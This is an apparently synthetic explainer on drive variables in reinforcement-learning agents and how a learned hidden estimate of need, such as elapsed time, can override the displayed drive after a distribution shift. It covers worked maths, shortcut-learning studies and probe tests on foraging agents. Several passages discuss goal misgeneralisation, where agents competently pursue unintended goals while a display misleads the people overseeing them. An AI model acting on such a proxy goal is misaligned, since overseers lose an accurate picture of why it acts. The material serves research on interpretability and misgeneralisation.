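# Divergence between an agent's engineered drive and its learned internal estimate of need

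## Drive variables and the hidden estimates that can replace them

Designers give some robots and simulated agents a number that stands for a need, such as hunger, fear or urgency. The number is meant to drive the agent's behaviour and show people the reason for it. A warehouse robot, for example, might have a hunger number that is near 0 when the battery is full and rises towards 100 as the charge runs down. A panel on its side shows the number to staff. The robot might still leave a half-stocked shelf to look for a charging point when the battery is 80 per cent full and the panel correctly reads 20.

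One explanation is that the robot learned its job on rough floors, where its charge ran down at about the same rate every day. Time since the last charge was as good a guide to hunger as the hunger number, and the robot's neural network came to rely on time. Later the company moved the robot to a smooth floor, where a charge lasts twice as long. The time-based guess now overestimates how far the battery has run down, and the robot acts on that guess.

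The invented robot is used here to define three terms. Its hunger number is a *drive variable*, a quantity that designers build into an agent to represent a need. The value shown on the panel, which the staff read as the robot's motive, is the *displayed drive*. The network's guess from elapsed time is a *hidden estimate*, a learned representation of the need formed from observations or memory.

The network's *policy* is the learned rule that turns its inputs and memory into actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor, γ, a little below 1. Reward depends on what the agent does, not on how the network computes it, so two policies that act alike throughout training earn the same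 reward even if one uses the hunger number and the other uses a count of minutes. Their behavior differs only under a *distribution shift*, a change between the situations an agent saw in training and those it meets later, such as the smooth floor.

### Drive as distance from a set point

The standard mathematics of drives comes from a theory about animals. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to the psychologist Clark Hull, who in 1943 described motivation as the reduction of drives that bodily needs set up. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a rule for computing reward. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as glucose and temperature within narrow bounds. Each quantity *i* has a current level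 $h_{i,t}$ at time *t* and an ideal level, or set point, $h_i^*$. The drive is the distance between the body's present state $H_t$ and the set point:

$$D(H_t)=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|h_i^*-h_{i,t}\right|^{n}\right)^{1/m}$$

The numbers *n* and *m* shape the curve; with both equal to 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance. If an action changes the body by an amount $K_t$ (a meal, say, or the effort of walking), the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

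$$r_t = D(H_t)-D(H_t+K_t)$$

Suppose energy is the only need, its set point is 100, and *n* = *m* = 1, so that drive is the distance between energy and 100. An agent with energy 60 has a drive of 40. Walking to some food uses 5 units, so energy falls to 55, drive rises to 45, and the reward is −5. The agent then eats 30 units, so energy rises to 85, drive falls to 15, and the reward is +30. The two rewards add up to 25, which equals the overall fall in drive from 40 to 15. If the agent ate the same meal at energy 90, its energy would overshoot to 120, its drive would rise from 10 to 20, and the reward would be −10.

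Keramati and Gutkin prefer *n* > *m* > 1 because the same food is then more rewarding to a hungrier animal. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive in this example is the square of the shortfall. A 30-unit meal gives a reward of 1,800 if it reduces the shortfall from 45 to 15, and 900 if it reduces it from 30 to 0.

Their main result is that an agent which maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to the set point as it can. In discrete steps the discounted rewards rearrange to

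$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t} r_t = D(H_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t} D(H_{t+1})$$

The starting drive $D(H_0)$ is fixed, so the only way to raise the left side is to lower the discounted sum of future drives on the right. (With γ = 1 this breaks down. The rewards then add up to starting drive minus final drive, whatever happened in between, and an agent could starve for weeks at no cost provided it ate at the end.)

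This makes a drive variable attractive to a designer, since one quantity defines what is good for the agent and also shows an observer what it lacks. But the result concerns reward. It requires the policy to act *as if* it tracked the drive, without specifying where the policy gets its information. Keramati and Gutkin's own model allows for a mistaken estimate. An animal benefits from food only after digestion, so in the model it computes reward from an estimate of the food's effect, based on taste and smell. Saccharin tastes sweet but has no calories, and animals still seek it. Keramati and Gutkin note that the equivalence between reward and bodily stability holds only while the estimate is unbiased. The animal is estimating what food will do rather than how hungry it is, but its estimate fails in the same way as the robot's, because a cue stops matching the real quantity.

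### Three ways to wire a drive

How far a hidden estimate can take over depends on where the designers connect the drive variable.

In *reward-only* wiring, the designers use the drive variable to compute reward during training and show it on the display, but they do not feed it to the network. Any sensitivity to need must then come from the network's own inference. Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024), in *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, trained some of their simulated foragers this way. Satiety ran from 0 to 100 and fell at a constant rate; food raised it and poison lowered it. The reward at each frame was the current level of satiety, whereas Keramati and Gutkin would use its change. The network saw only images. The researchers then checked whether satiety predicted the network's running forecast of its future reward. It did not in networks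 without memory, but it did in recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. The recurrent networks had formed an estimate of satiety without receiving it as an input. Under this wiring, the policy's reliance on the displayed drive, meaning how much the action changes when only that quantity changes, is zero by construction. Tampering with the display would not change the robot's behaviour. Any agreement between the display and behaviour comes from training, and lasts as long as conditions resemble training.

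*Parallel* wiring makes the drive variable one input among others that carry the same information. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (Hayes, 2026), for example, describes foraging agents that receive energy as one of seven inputs. Agents wired this way can rely on the drive variable fully, partly or not at all, and there is some evidence for both extremes. When Sokoloski and colleagues added satiety as an input, their agents learned to wait in front of food while nearly full, and wasted much less of it. Recurrent agents without the input did not learn to wait, although they could estimate their own satiety. A network may therefore use a designed signal even when it could work out the same information itself.

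It may do so, however, and the clearest recent evidence comes from robots that take spoken-style instructions. An instruction is not a drive, but it has the same position in the design. It is meant to decide what the robot does, and it comes with a camera image that usually implies the same action. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction so that it named a different object within reach. Across four robot policies in simulation, between 86.5 and 98.3 per cent of trials still went towards the old object, and between 0.5 and 13.0 per cent towards the newly named one. Linear probes (simple models trained to read a quantity out of internal activity) recovered the new target accurately, so the network had encoded it. The instruction also had some influence on behaviour, though rarely on which object the robot went towards.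 Replacing it with an unrelated sentence cut one policy's success on the same family of tasks from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent. Training may have given the policies little need to use the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy that never received instructions succeeded on 44.6 per cent of 24 household tasks, against 47.8 per cent for one that did, in scenes much like those of training.

In *sole-route* wiring, need can affect action only through the drive variable. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026), a review of designs that borrow from the body's sense of its own condition, distinguishes internal variables that directly influence control from "passive telemetry", which does not. The review also describes a proposal in which a set of internal variables forms the only path between an agent's inner and outer states. The simulated agent in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement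 Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) comes close to sole-route wiring. It learns about its body only through the differences between its internal levels and their set points, and it chooses each action from the current state, with no memory of earlier states.

If that route is the only one, a hidden estimate has no other source of information, and the displayed drive is at least the right place to look for the motive. This condition is hard to meet. An agent that remembers where it last found food can probably also tell how long ago that was, and a clock, a step counter or a view of the charging station could each provide information about need by another route. The drive variable can also carry other information if the network computes it, though not if a fixed formula computes it from a battery gauge. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in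 Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) examines classifiers that must pass their information through components with human-readable labels. Training forces each component to predict its label but does nothing to keep other information out, so in the worst case one component could encode the entire input. A "hunger" unit trained this way might carry both hunger and the time of day, and later layers could act on either.

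### Five conditions for a full case

A complete instance of the problem needs all of the following:

1. Designers built a drive variable to stand for a need.
2. The network holds a hidden estimate of the same need.
3. The two agree in training, closely enough that acting on either earns about the same reward.
4. A distribution shift makes them disagree.
5. The agent's action then follows the hidden estimate.

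No known study shows all five conditions in one system, and each experiment supplies evidence for only some of them. Conditions 2 and 5 are particularly easy to confuse. The recurrent foragers of Sokoloski and colleagues carried information about their satiety and still wasted more food than agents with no memory, so finding an estimate inside a network does not establish that a given action depends on it. Evidence for condition 5 has to come from intervention. *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System* (Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven, 2025) provides some. Its foragers received their stored energy as an input, and some units in the network came to track it. When the researchers clamped those units to values that represented low reserves, the foragers drew together sooner, as hungry ones do. Nothing in the experiment had made the representation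 diverge from the true reserves before the clamping, so conditions 3 and 4 remain untested there.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) contains a precise counterpart to conditions 3 and 4. In its setup, a true goal and a proxy goal mostly call for the same behaviour. A fraction α of training situations are "distinguishing", meaning that a policy that is optimal for the proxy can score badly on the true goal. After deployment, this fraction rises to β. If rewards are scaled so that the best possible total in any situation is 1 and the worst is 0, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average in training. Training that accepts any policy within ε of the best can therefore accept the proxy-following policy when α is no larger than ε.

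The same arithmetic applies when a robot can judge its hunger by either elapsed time or battery charge. Suppose the two signals call for different actions on one training day in 200, and training stops within 1 per cent of the best possible score. A robot that used only elapsed time could then pass training. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often it will. In practice, training tends to favour whichever of two matching signals is easier to learn from.

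### What the problem is not

A faulty sensor produces a different failure. If the battery gauge sticks at 80 per cent and the robot works until it stops, the panel shows the wrong charge, but it still shows the reading the robot acted on. Repairing the gauge fixes the behaviour. In the warehouse example the gauge is accurate, so there is nothing to repair. The hidden estimate could even be more accurate than the drive variable, if the battery had aged and the drive formula still assumed a new one, but the panel would still mislead anyone who read it as the robot's reason for acting.

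This divergence can arise even when the reward is exactly right and every action in training was rewarded correctly. A badly chosen reward is a different problem, because the fault is in what the designers asked for. If they had rewarded the robot for time spent at the charging point, it would have stayed there from the first week of training.

The warehouse robot lacks the capacities that deception requires. A deceptive agent produces a false signal because of what the signal will make someone believe. A fixed formula, not the robot's policy, writes to the panel, and nothing in training favored representing the staff or their beliefs. It is harder to tell whether a system is being deceptive when it generates its own account of its motives, as language models do.

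The most closely related problem is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent that behaved as intended in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. If the cheese is moved, the mouse may still run skilfully to the empty corner. An agent that has generalised wrongly can look as purposeful as one that has generalised well, because its choices can still be orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 100 agents to fetch objects of a particular colour and shape, then offered them pairs of objects in combinations outside their training. A single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the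 pairs not used to fit the scores.

Some cases will count as both problems, but the problems differ in two ways. First, the warehouse robot may have kept the intended goal of staying charged and misjudged only how urgent it is. Second, the maze mouse has no panel, so observers can judge it only by its path, and they will soon notice if it runs past the cheese. The warehouse staff see a reading of 20 on the robot's panel, so when it drives off they will look for a blocked aisle or a navigation fault and check hunger last.

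## A worked example: an agent with two matching signals of hunger

A hypothetical agent, much simpler than the warehouse robot, shows how a hidden estimate takes over, and its behaviour is easy to work out by hand. The agent decides only whether to eat, and it has two inputs. The first is its displayed hunger, *d*, which runs from 0 (full) to 1 (starving). The second, *p*, is a learned feature that grows with the time since the last meal. Throughout training the agent burns energy at a steady rate, so hunger and time rise together and *p* always equals 3*d*.

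The agent combines the two inputs into a score,

$$s = w_1 d + w_2 p$$

and eats when the score is above 0.5. Training adjusts the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ to make the score equal *d*.

### Many perfect fits, and the one that training finds

Because *p* = 3*d* in training, the score is $(w_1+3w_2)d$, which equals *d* for any of the infinitely many pairs of weights with $w_1+3w_2=1$. An agent with weights 1 and 0 uses only its displayed hunger. One with weights 0 and 1/3 uses only time, and one with weights −2 and 1 counts displayed hunger against eating. All of them act identically in training, so which weights the agent learns depends on the training algorithm.

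The usual algorithm is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Take the error *L* to be half the average squared difference between the score and *d*, and write *m* for the average of $d^2$ over the training data. Then

$$L=\frac{m}{2}(w_1+3w_2-1)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}=m(w_1+3w_2-1),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}=3m(w_1+3w_2-1)$$

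Because *p* is three times as large as *d*, the second slope is always three times the first, and each step moves $w_2$ three times as far as $w_1$. If both weights start at zero, $w_2$ stays equal to $3w_1$, and the only perfect fit with that ratio is $w_1=0.1$, $w_2=0.3$. If training covers hunger evenly from 0 to 1, then *m* = 1/3. With a step size of 0.15, the weights are 0.05 and 0.15 after one step and 0.075 and 0.225 after two, and each step halves the remaining gap.

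In training, the finished score is 0.1*d* + 0.3 × 3*d*, or 0.1*d* + 0.9*d*. So 90 per cent of it comes through *p*.

This pair is also the perfect fit closest to zero, the one with the smallest norm. Its squared weights add up to 0.10, compared with 0.11 for the agent that uses only time and 1 for the agent that uses only displayed hunger. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues explain why gradient descent ends there in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017). Every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero always remain such a combination, and the smallest-norm fit is the only perfect fit of that kind. *Support Vectors and Gradient Dynamics of Single-Neuron ReLU Networks* (2022) restates the result in a form that covers redundant inputs like these.

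### When the two signals part

After training, the agent's days become less regular. One day it rests for a long time without eating and uses little energy, so *d* = 0.2 and *p* = 2.4. In training, a *p* of 2.4 went with a hunger of 0.8. The score is 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74, and the agent eats even though it displays little hunger. On another day it works hard soon after a meal, so *d* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.3. The score is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the agent does not eat even though it displays great hunger.

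For a general rule, suppose *p* = *kd* in training, and let *h* = *p*/*k* be the hunger that *p* implies. This *h* is the agent's hidden estimate. The smallest-norm weights then give

$$s=\frac{d+k^2h}{1+k^2}$$

With an eating threshold θ, the agent acts against its display when *d* and *h* fall on opposite sides of θ and

$$k^2\,|h-\theta|>|d-\theta|$$

Here *k* = 3, so the agent eats when the hidden estimate is above the threshold by more than a ninth of the display's shortfall below it. Even at a displayed hunger of zero, the agent eats once *h* exceeds 0.556. Even a large mismatch has no effect on the action if both values are on the same side of the threshold. At *d* = 0.6 and *p* = 3 the score is 0.96, and the agent eats, as it would if it acted on the display alone.

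The share that goes through *p* is $k^2/(1+k^2)$, which depends on the units of *p*. If the designers measured time in units nine times as large, *p* would equal *d*/3 in training and its share would fall from 90 to 10 per cent, even though the agent's inputs would contain the same information. The agent would then stay away from food on the restful day (score 0.26) and eat on the hard one (0.82).

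The optimizer and the starting weights also matter. Wilson and colleagues prove that Adam, a popular algorithm that scales each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients, can settle on weights of equal size, which in this example would both be 0.25. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) studies a two-layer linear network that, when started from very small weights, finds the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Here, that fit uses time alone. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks* (2024) shows that gradient descent can reach any chosen perfect fit from suitable starting weights. The table applies these results to the hunger agent.

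| Training method | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Share through *p* | Score at *d* = 0.2, *p* = 2.4 | Score at *d* = 0.9, *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | 0.1 | 0.3 | 90% | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Adam from zero | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Two-layer linear network, tiny starting weights | 0 | 0.333 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Gradient descent from $w_1$ = 0.5, $w_2$ = 0 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 45% | 0.47 | 0.54 |

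The first three agents act against their displayed hunger on both days. The fourth, which started with higher displayed hunger, narrowly acts in line with it.

The training algorithm also affects what nonlinear networks learn. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits with an added pixel feature that also predicted the label. Plain stochastic gradient descent could do better than Muon, a newer algorithm, when the added feature was faint. When the feature was strong, Muon did better because it learned both features at once.

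### Noise and delay

So far the agent's reliance on time has been an accident of scale and starting point. Noise can make it the right choice. Suppose *d* and *h* are now two imperfect readings of the agent's true hunger, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1. The best way to combine them gives each a weight proportional to the inverse of its variance, a rule that Ghosh and Butler (2026), in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, set out for animals that combine their senses:

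$$w_h=\frac{1/0.1^2}{1/0.3^2+1/0.1^2}=\frac{100}{11.1+100}=0.9$$

Again, 90 per cent of the score comes from elapsed time. The combined reading has a standard deviation of 0.095, only slightly below the 0.1 for time alone. (The 0.1 is the noise in *h*, on the same scale as *d*.) The rule assumes the two errors are independent. If their correlation were one third, the best weight on displayed hunger would be zero.

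These weights are right for the noise in training, but the agent has no way to revise them when time becomes a poor predictor. Ghosh and Butler also describe models of perception that first estimate whether two signals share a cause, and keep them separate if they probably do not. An agent built that way might detect the problem, but on the restful day *d* and *h* differ by 0.6, which is only 1.9 standard deviations of their usual difference.

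There is evidence that networks weight signals by reliability. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four models a picture and a passage that supported different answers, then blurred the picture or replaced words in the passage. The models shifted towards the less degraded source. A weighted sum of the two sources' evidence, with two fitted weights per model and dataset, explained 80 to 86 per cent of the variation in three models' preferences and 69 per cent in the fourth. A rule that followed the more confident source explained 45 to 61 per cent. However, blur is visible in the picture itself, whereas the hunger agent cannot tell from *p* that its metabolism has changed.

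Delay in the display is another reason for the agent to prefer a learned estimate. Suppose true hunger rises by 0.05 a minute, a meal resets it to zero, and the display runs four minutes late. Just before a meal at a true hunger of 0.5, the display reads 0.3. Just after the meal it still reads 0.3, although true hunger is now zero. An agent that used only the current display couldn't tell these two moments apart, so it would either miss the meal or keep eating after it. The time since the last meal distinguishes them immediately. If training rewards well-timed meals, the network will learn to rely more on that time and less on a display with a slow sensor or heavy smoothing, even though the display's readings are correct a few minutes later.

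### Which signals trained networks adopt

In real networks, one of the strongest influences on which signal a network uses is how easily it can extract each one. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures where two features, such as colour and shape, both predicted the label perfectly. A simple decoder could recover colour from the trained network much better than shape, and shape better than texture, which was the same order as in the untrained network. Sometimes the less recoverable feature was harder to recover than it had been before training, even though it predicted every label. If an agent's network relies on a hidden estimate of hunger instead of the drive variable, the drive variable could become harder to recover in the same way.

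A network can also rely more on an easy signal than on a more accurate one. In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network strings of 32 bits containing two signals. A single linear layer could read the easy signal, while the hard one required a nonlinear comparison between bits. The hard signal matched the label 90 per cent of the time, but the network relied more on the easy signal even when it matched only 80 per cent of the time.

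A head start also matters, as it did for the fourth agent in the table. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports instruction-swapping tests on simulated robots, like those of Jiang and colleagues. When one scene served ten tasks, so that only the instruction identified the task, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction in 97 per cent of episodes. When the arrangement of objects already identified the task, it did so in 0 to 1 per cent. For a second policy, π0.5, the figures were 97 and 28 per cent. These results seem to follow a simple rule, that networks drop a signal that adds nothing in training.

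The researchers then tried to produce the effect deliberately. They returned to the ten-task scene and fine-tuned OpenVLA with a coloured square in every training image, using a different colour for each task. The square identified the task perfectly, which made the instruction redundant, yet the robot still followed swapped instructions in 92 per cent of episodes, compared with 93 per cent without the square. Earlier training had already taught it to use instructions, so the square could improve little. The hunger agent would behave the same way if it started from weights of 1 and 0, because its error would already be zero and gradient descent would never move any weight onto time.

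When neither signal has a clear advantage, chance can determine which one a model learns to use. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained small language models on invented documents that stated a value several times and then updated it once. The right answer was always both the latest value and the rarest one. All 75 training runs reached at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. To see which rule the models had learned, they edited documents so that the latest value was no longer the rarest, then measured how often the edit moved a model in the direction expected if it tracked rarity. In one setting, three runs that differed only in their random seed gave 10, 48 and 98 per cent, so a single run could have wrongly suggested that the setting reliably produces one rule.

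Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same dependence on chance in agents that learn from reward. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. In one set of runs, the goal was a yellow line, which appears equally in the red and green channels of the image, on a black background. When they then gave the agents a choice between a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. The agents had apparently learned to find the goal through one colour channel or the other, and only the random seed differed between them.

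A shortcut can form even when the two signals match imperfectly. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model that could search the web or run Python code. During training, they attached a label resembling a web-index entry to every factual question, where searching helped. The same label then raised the rate of searches on school maths problems, where searching did not help, from 0.9 to 40.1 per cent. Accuracy was 83.0 per cent with the label and 84.4 per cent without it, so a test that checked only the answers would have revealed little of the problem. With a different cue and harder maths problems, the increase was 21.7 percentage points when the cue accompanied every factual question in training, 11.7 points when it accompanied 80 per cent of them, and zero at 70 per cent. These results come from one training run at each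 level, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

The amount of training data may also affect which signal the agent relies on. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that a network moves from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature once there is enough data for the gain in accuracy to justify the extra complexity. Networks trained on their partly synthetic benchmark learned features in the predicted order.

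### Where the linear example stops being a guide

The hunger agent's 90 per cent figure depends on its two signals matching exactly in training. Suppose one training situation in 200 had been the restful day, with *d* = 0.2 and *p* = 2.4. Only the weights 1 and 0 would then fit all the data, and gradient descent would eventually find them. The weights would first move quickly to about 0.1 and 0.3, as before. At the same step size of 0.15, they would then need about 2,900 steps to halve the remaining distance to 1 and 0. If training stopped early, the agent would still respond mainly to time, but if training ran long enough, it would act on its display.

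A deep network, however, might rely on the hidden estimate even when the training data contain evidence against it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the answer) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it). They generated data with two related but imperfect features, amplified the less reliable one to make it more available, and compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier. Linear networks came close to the best balance despite the amplification. Adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units biased a network towards the amplified feature, and deeper networks were more biased. Hermann and colleagues also proved, for an approximation of very wide two-layer networks, that the linear version has no such bias, whereas the version with ReLU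 units (a common nonlinear type) always favours the more available of two equally predictive features.

Describing a deep network as giving two signals fixed weights can also be wrong. In another experiment from *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, six models estimated the position of a marker from a picture and a sentence that disagreed slightly. Between 39 and 78 per cent of their answers copied the midpoint of the range given in the sentence. An average weight of 0.3 on the picture often meant that a model ignored the picture in most answers and used it in the others. A hunger agent built on a deep network might likewise follow its display on some occasions and its clock on others.

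The example also supplies *p* ready-made, whereas a real network would have to estimate elapsed time from its memory. The drive variable arrives as a finished number, and Hermann and Lampinen's results suggest that the network should rely on the easier signal. The foragers that Sokoloski and colleagues trained did use their satiety input. But a drive variable may be one number beside thousands of pixels, and the size of a signal also matters. When Hermann and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, it relied more on the larger shape even when the smaller one's colour was the better predictor. If an agent can see its charging station or an empty food bowl, the view may therefore influence its behaviour more than the number its designers meant it to use.

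## Foraging agents with a built-in energy variable

The hunger agent's reliance on time is visible in its two weights. A trained recurrent network spreads the same information over many units, so researchers have to infer what drives its actions from probes and interventions. Hayes used both methods on foraging agents that receive their own energy as an input. Using probes, Hayes found energy information in many parts of the networks, but neutralising the energy input barely changed the agents' performance.

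### The task and the policies

Each episode takes place on a 7-by-7 grid with three resources and three threats. The agent can move in four directions, stay where it is, or try to consume. Consuming works only on a square with an unconsumed resource, where it gives the agent reward and restores energy. A failed attempt reduces reward, and touching a threat reduces both reward and energy. The episode ends when the agent has consumed all three resources, when its energy runs out, or after 40 steps.

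At each step the agent receives seven numbers. Two give a noisy direction to the nearest remaining resource, and two give a noisy direction to the nearest threat. The other three are the agent's energy, the fraction of the episode that has passed, and a contact signal that shows whether the agent is standing on a resource. Energy is the drive variable, with low energy representing strong need, and it is fed in alongside the other inputs. The agent is rewarded for consuming resources rather than for reducing its drive, so energy matters mainly because running out of it ends the episode.

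Hayes compared trained policies of two kinds, a recurrent network and several spiking networks, whose units build up a charge and fire when it passes a threshold. In the spiking networks, energy also adjusts how strongly the units respond and how easily they fire, which gives it a second route into the policy. Both kinds also receive a "trace", a decaying record of recent observations.

An episode counts as a success if the agent consumes all three resources, touches threats fewer than three times and succeeds in at least half of its attempts to consume. Under ordinary conditions, the best policy succeeded in 98.1 per cent of episodes. With no contact sensor, the best success rate was 26.4 per cent.

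### What the probes found and what the interventions changed

Hayes scored the probes on how well they detected low energy, using ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen low-energy moment a higher score than a randomly chosen moment when energy was not low. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Accuracy would be misleading because energy was low in only 10.4 per cent of a set of 825,000 sampled moments. A probe that always answered "not low" would have been right almost 90 per cent of the time, with a ROC-AUC of 0.5.

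A probe that used the full observation scored 1 because energy is one of the seven inputs. A probe that used only the other six scored 0.663. Elapsed time, the cue that misled the warehouse robot, is one of those six, so it must be a weak guide to hunger in this task.

A probe of the networks' internal dynamics scored 0.927 even after Hayes removed explicit energy terms from its data. Under the same condition, the recurrent and spiking core alone gave 0.886, and the trace alone gave 0.798. The analysis never used the same training seed for both fitting and testing, so these scores hold across separately trained networks. The networks therefore carried a good deal of information about low energy that a probe could not get directly from the other inputs.

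The interventions altered the trained policies during evaluation, without retraining them. The table gives the average change in the proportion of successful episodes, the proportion of episodes in which the agent consumed nothing, and the reward.

| Change to the trained policy | Success | Nothing consumed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutralising the energy input | −0.008 | −0.025 | +0.37 |
| Removing energy-based modulation | −0.038 | +0.039 | −2.12 |
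| Resetting the memory state at every step | −0.214 | +0.168 | −9.50 |
| Zeroing the trace | −0.313 | +0.002 | −7.34 |
| Zeroing the contact sensor | −0.373 | +0.368 | −18.95 |

Neutralising the energy input lost the agents about one success in every 125 episodes, while zeroing the contact sensor lost them more than one in every three. Without energy information, the agents even earned slightly more reward and ended with nothing slightly less often. A panel showing the energy input would have explained very little of these agents' behaviour.

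### Copying, reconstruction and non-use

The simplest explanation for the probe results is that the network copied its energy input into memory. Hayes removed explicit energy terms from the probe's data, but the network still received the energy value at every step. Even an untrained recurrent network retains some of its recent input, so a good probe score doesn't necessarily mean that the network learned to retain this information because it was useful.

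In the foraging agents of Chaturvedi and colleagues, some units tracked energy, which is direct evidence of copying. To find these units, the researchers placed a single agent at the same starting point and held its stored energy at 10, 20, 30 or 40. The units moved towards saturation as the fixed value fell, while most others stayed the same. The agent's history could not explain the differences between runs, so these units must have followed the energy value itself.

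An agent in Hayes's task could also reconstruct its energy level. Meals raise energy and threats lower it, so an agent that remembered both could estimate how much it had left, and its clock would help if moving also used energy. A network can add up such events over an episode, which may be why its memory scored better than the inputs without energy. The trace's score of 0.798 doesn't confirm this, because the trace is built from observations that include energy and so may also contain a copy of it.

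The third possibility, non-use, is that the network carries information about energy but gains little by acting on it. An agent in this task should collect all three resources whatever its energy level. It loses nothing by eating while nearly full, whereas the foragers that Sokoloski and colleagues trained could waste food by eating too soon. Hayes also tested a hand-written rule that follows resource cues, senses contact and avoids threats. Apparently without using energy information, the rule did much better than random behaviour, though worse than the trained policies.

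More than one of these explanations may be true, because copying and reconstruction concern where the information came from, while non-use concerns its effect on action. If the network copied its energy input and acted on the copy, neutralising the input should have corrupted the copy and changed the agent's behaviour. The change of −0.008 counts against that combination. But the same small change would also be expected if the network acted on a reconstructed estimate or ignored energy altogether.

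Even the case against acting on a copy is incomplete. Energy was seldom low, so if the neutral value was close to a comfortable reading, the agents still received roughly the right information most of the time. An effect that occurs only when energy is low could also look small in an average. If energy mattered in one episode in ten, and success fell by 8 percentage points in those episodes, the overall fall would be 0.8 points, the same as Hayes found. In the spiking networks, energy-based modulation may also have compensated for the missing input, because the tests removed the two only separately.

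Resetting the memory at every step cut success by 0.214, but this does not settle the matter either, because the memory presumably also held information about where resources and threats were. Hayes also warns that such lesions may put a policy into states unlike any it met in training. It would be more useful to measure the low-energy probe's score after neutralising the input. A score near 0.66 would suggest copying, and one near 0.9 would suggest reconstruction. Neutralising the input lowered the average ROC-AUC for predicting three future events by 0.021, but the published results do not give its effect on detecting low energy.

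It seems most likely that the network copies the energy variable but makes little use of the copy, because this requires only an ordinary recurrent network and a task in which hunger rarely changes the best action. If so, the agent has no hidden estimate competing with the drive variable. It is still possible that the network reconstructs its own estimate, and this would be the most important possibility if someone moved these agents to a new environment.

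### A conflict test for this task

The test requires a situation in which hunger should change what the agent does. For example, one resource might lie two squares away beside a threat, and another six squares away along a clear path. An agent that is nearly out of energy should take the near one, while a well-supplied agent has enough energy for the longer walk. The agents would probably need training on choices like this, since the original task gave them little reason to learn the difference.

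In an invented example of the test, energy starts at 20, falls by 0.5 at each step, rises by 5 with each resource and falls by 2 with each threat contact. After 20 steps, an agent that has eaten once and touched no threats has 20 − 10 + 5 = 15. An agent that has eaten nothing and touched two threats has 20 − 10 − 4 = 6. The experimenter brings both agents to the same square and offers them the same choice, then repeats the two episodes with each agent shown the other's energy readings.

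| Energy input | Energy implied by events | Agent that follows the input | Agent that follows its reconstruction | Agent that ignores energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | far, safe | far, safe | same choice in every row |
| 6 | 6 | near, risky | near, risky | same choice in every row |
| 6 | 15 | near, risky | far, safe | same choice in every row |
| 15 | 6 | far, safe | near, risky | same choice in every row |

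The two rows where the values match show whether the agent's choice depends on energy at all. If it makes the same choice in both, the swapped rows cannot show which source it uses.

The swap has to last for the whole episode. If the experimenter changed the reading only at the moment of choice, the network might act on a copy of the previous step's true reading, and its choice would look like reconstruction. With a full swap, the network can copy only swapped readings. A probe can then help even if the agent's choices don't depend on energy. If the probe's output follows the swapped readings, the network has copied them. If the output follows the meals and threat contacts instead, the network has reconstructed its energy level from those events.

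A second version keeps the input accurate but changes the energy used per step from 0.5 units to 0.25. The agent that has eaten nothing and touched two threats now has 11 units left, as the input shows, but an estimate that still assumes the old rate would be 6. If the agent chooses the near, risky resource when the input is 11 and the estimate is 6, but the far one when both are 11, it is acting on the outdated estimate. This would be the same failure as the warehouse robot's, in a system small enough to examine.

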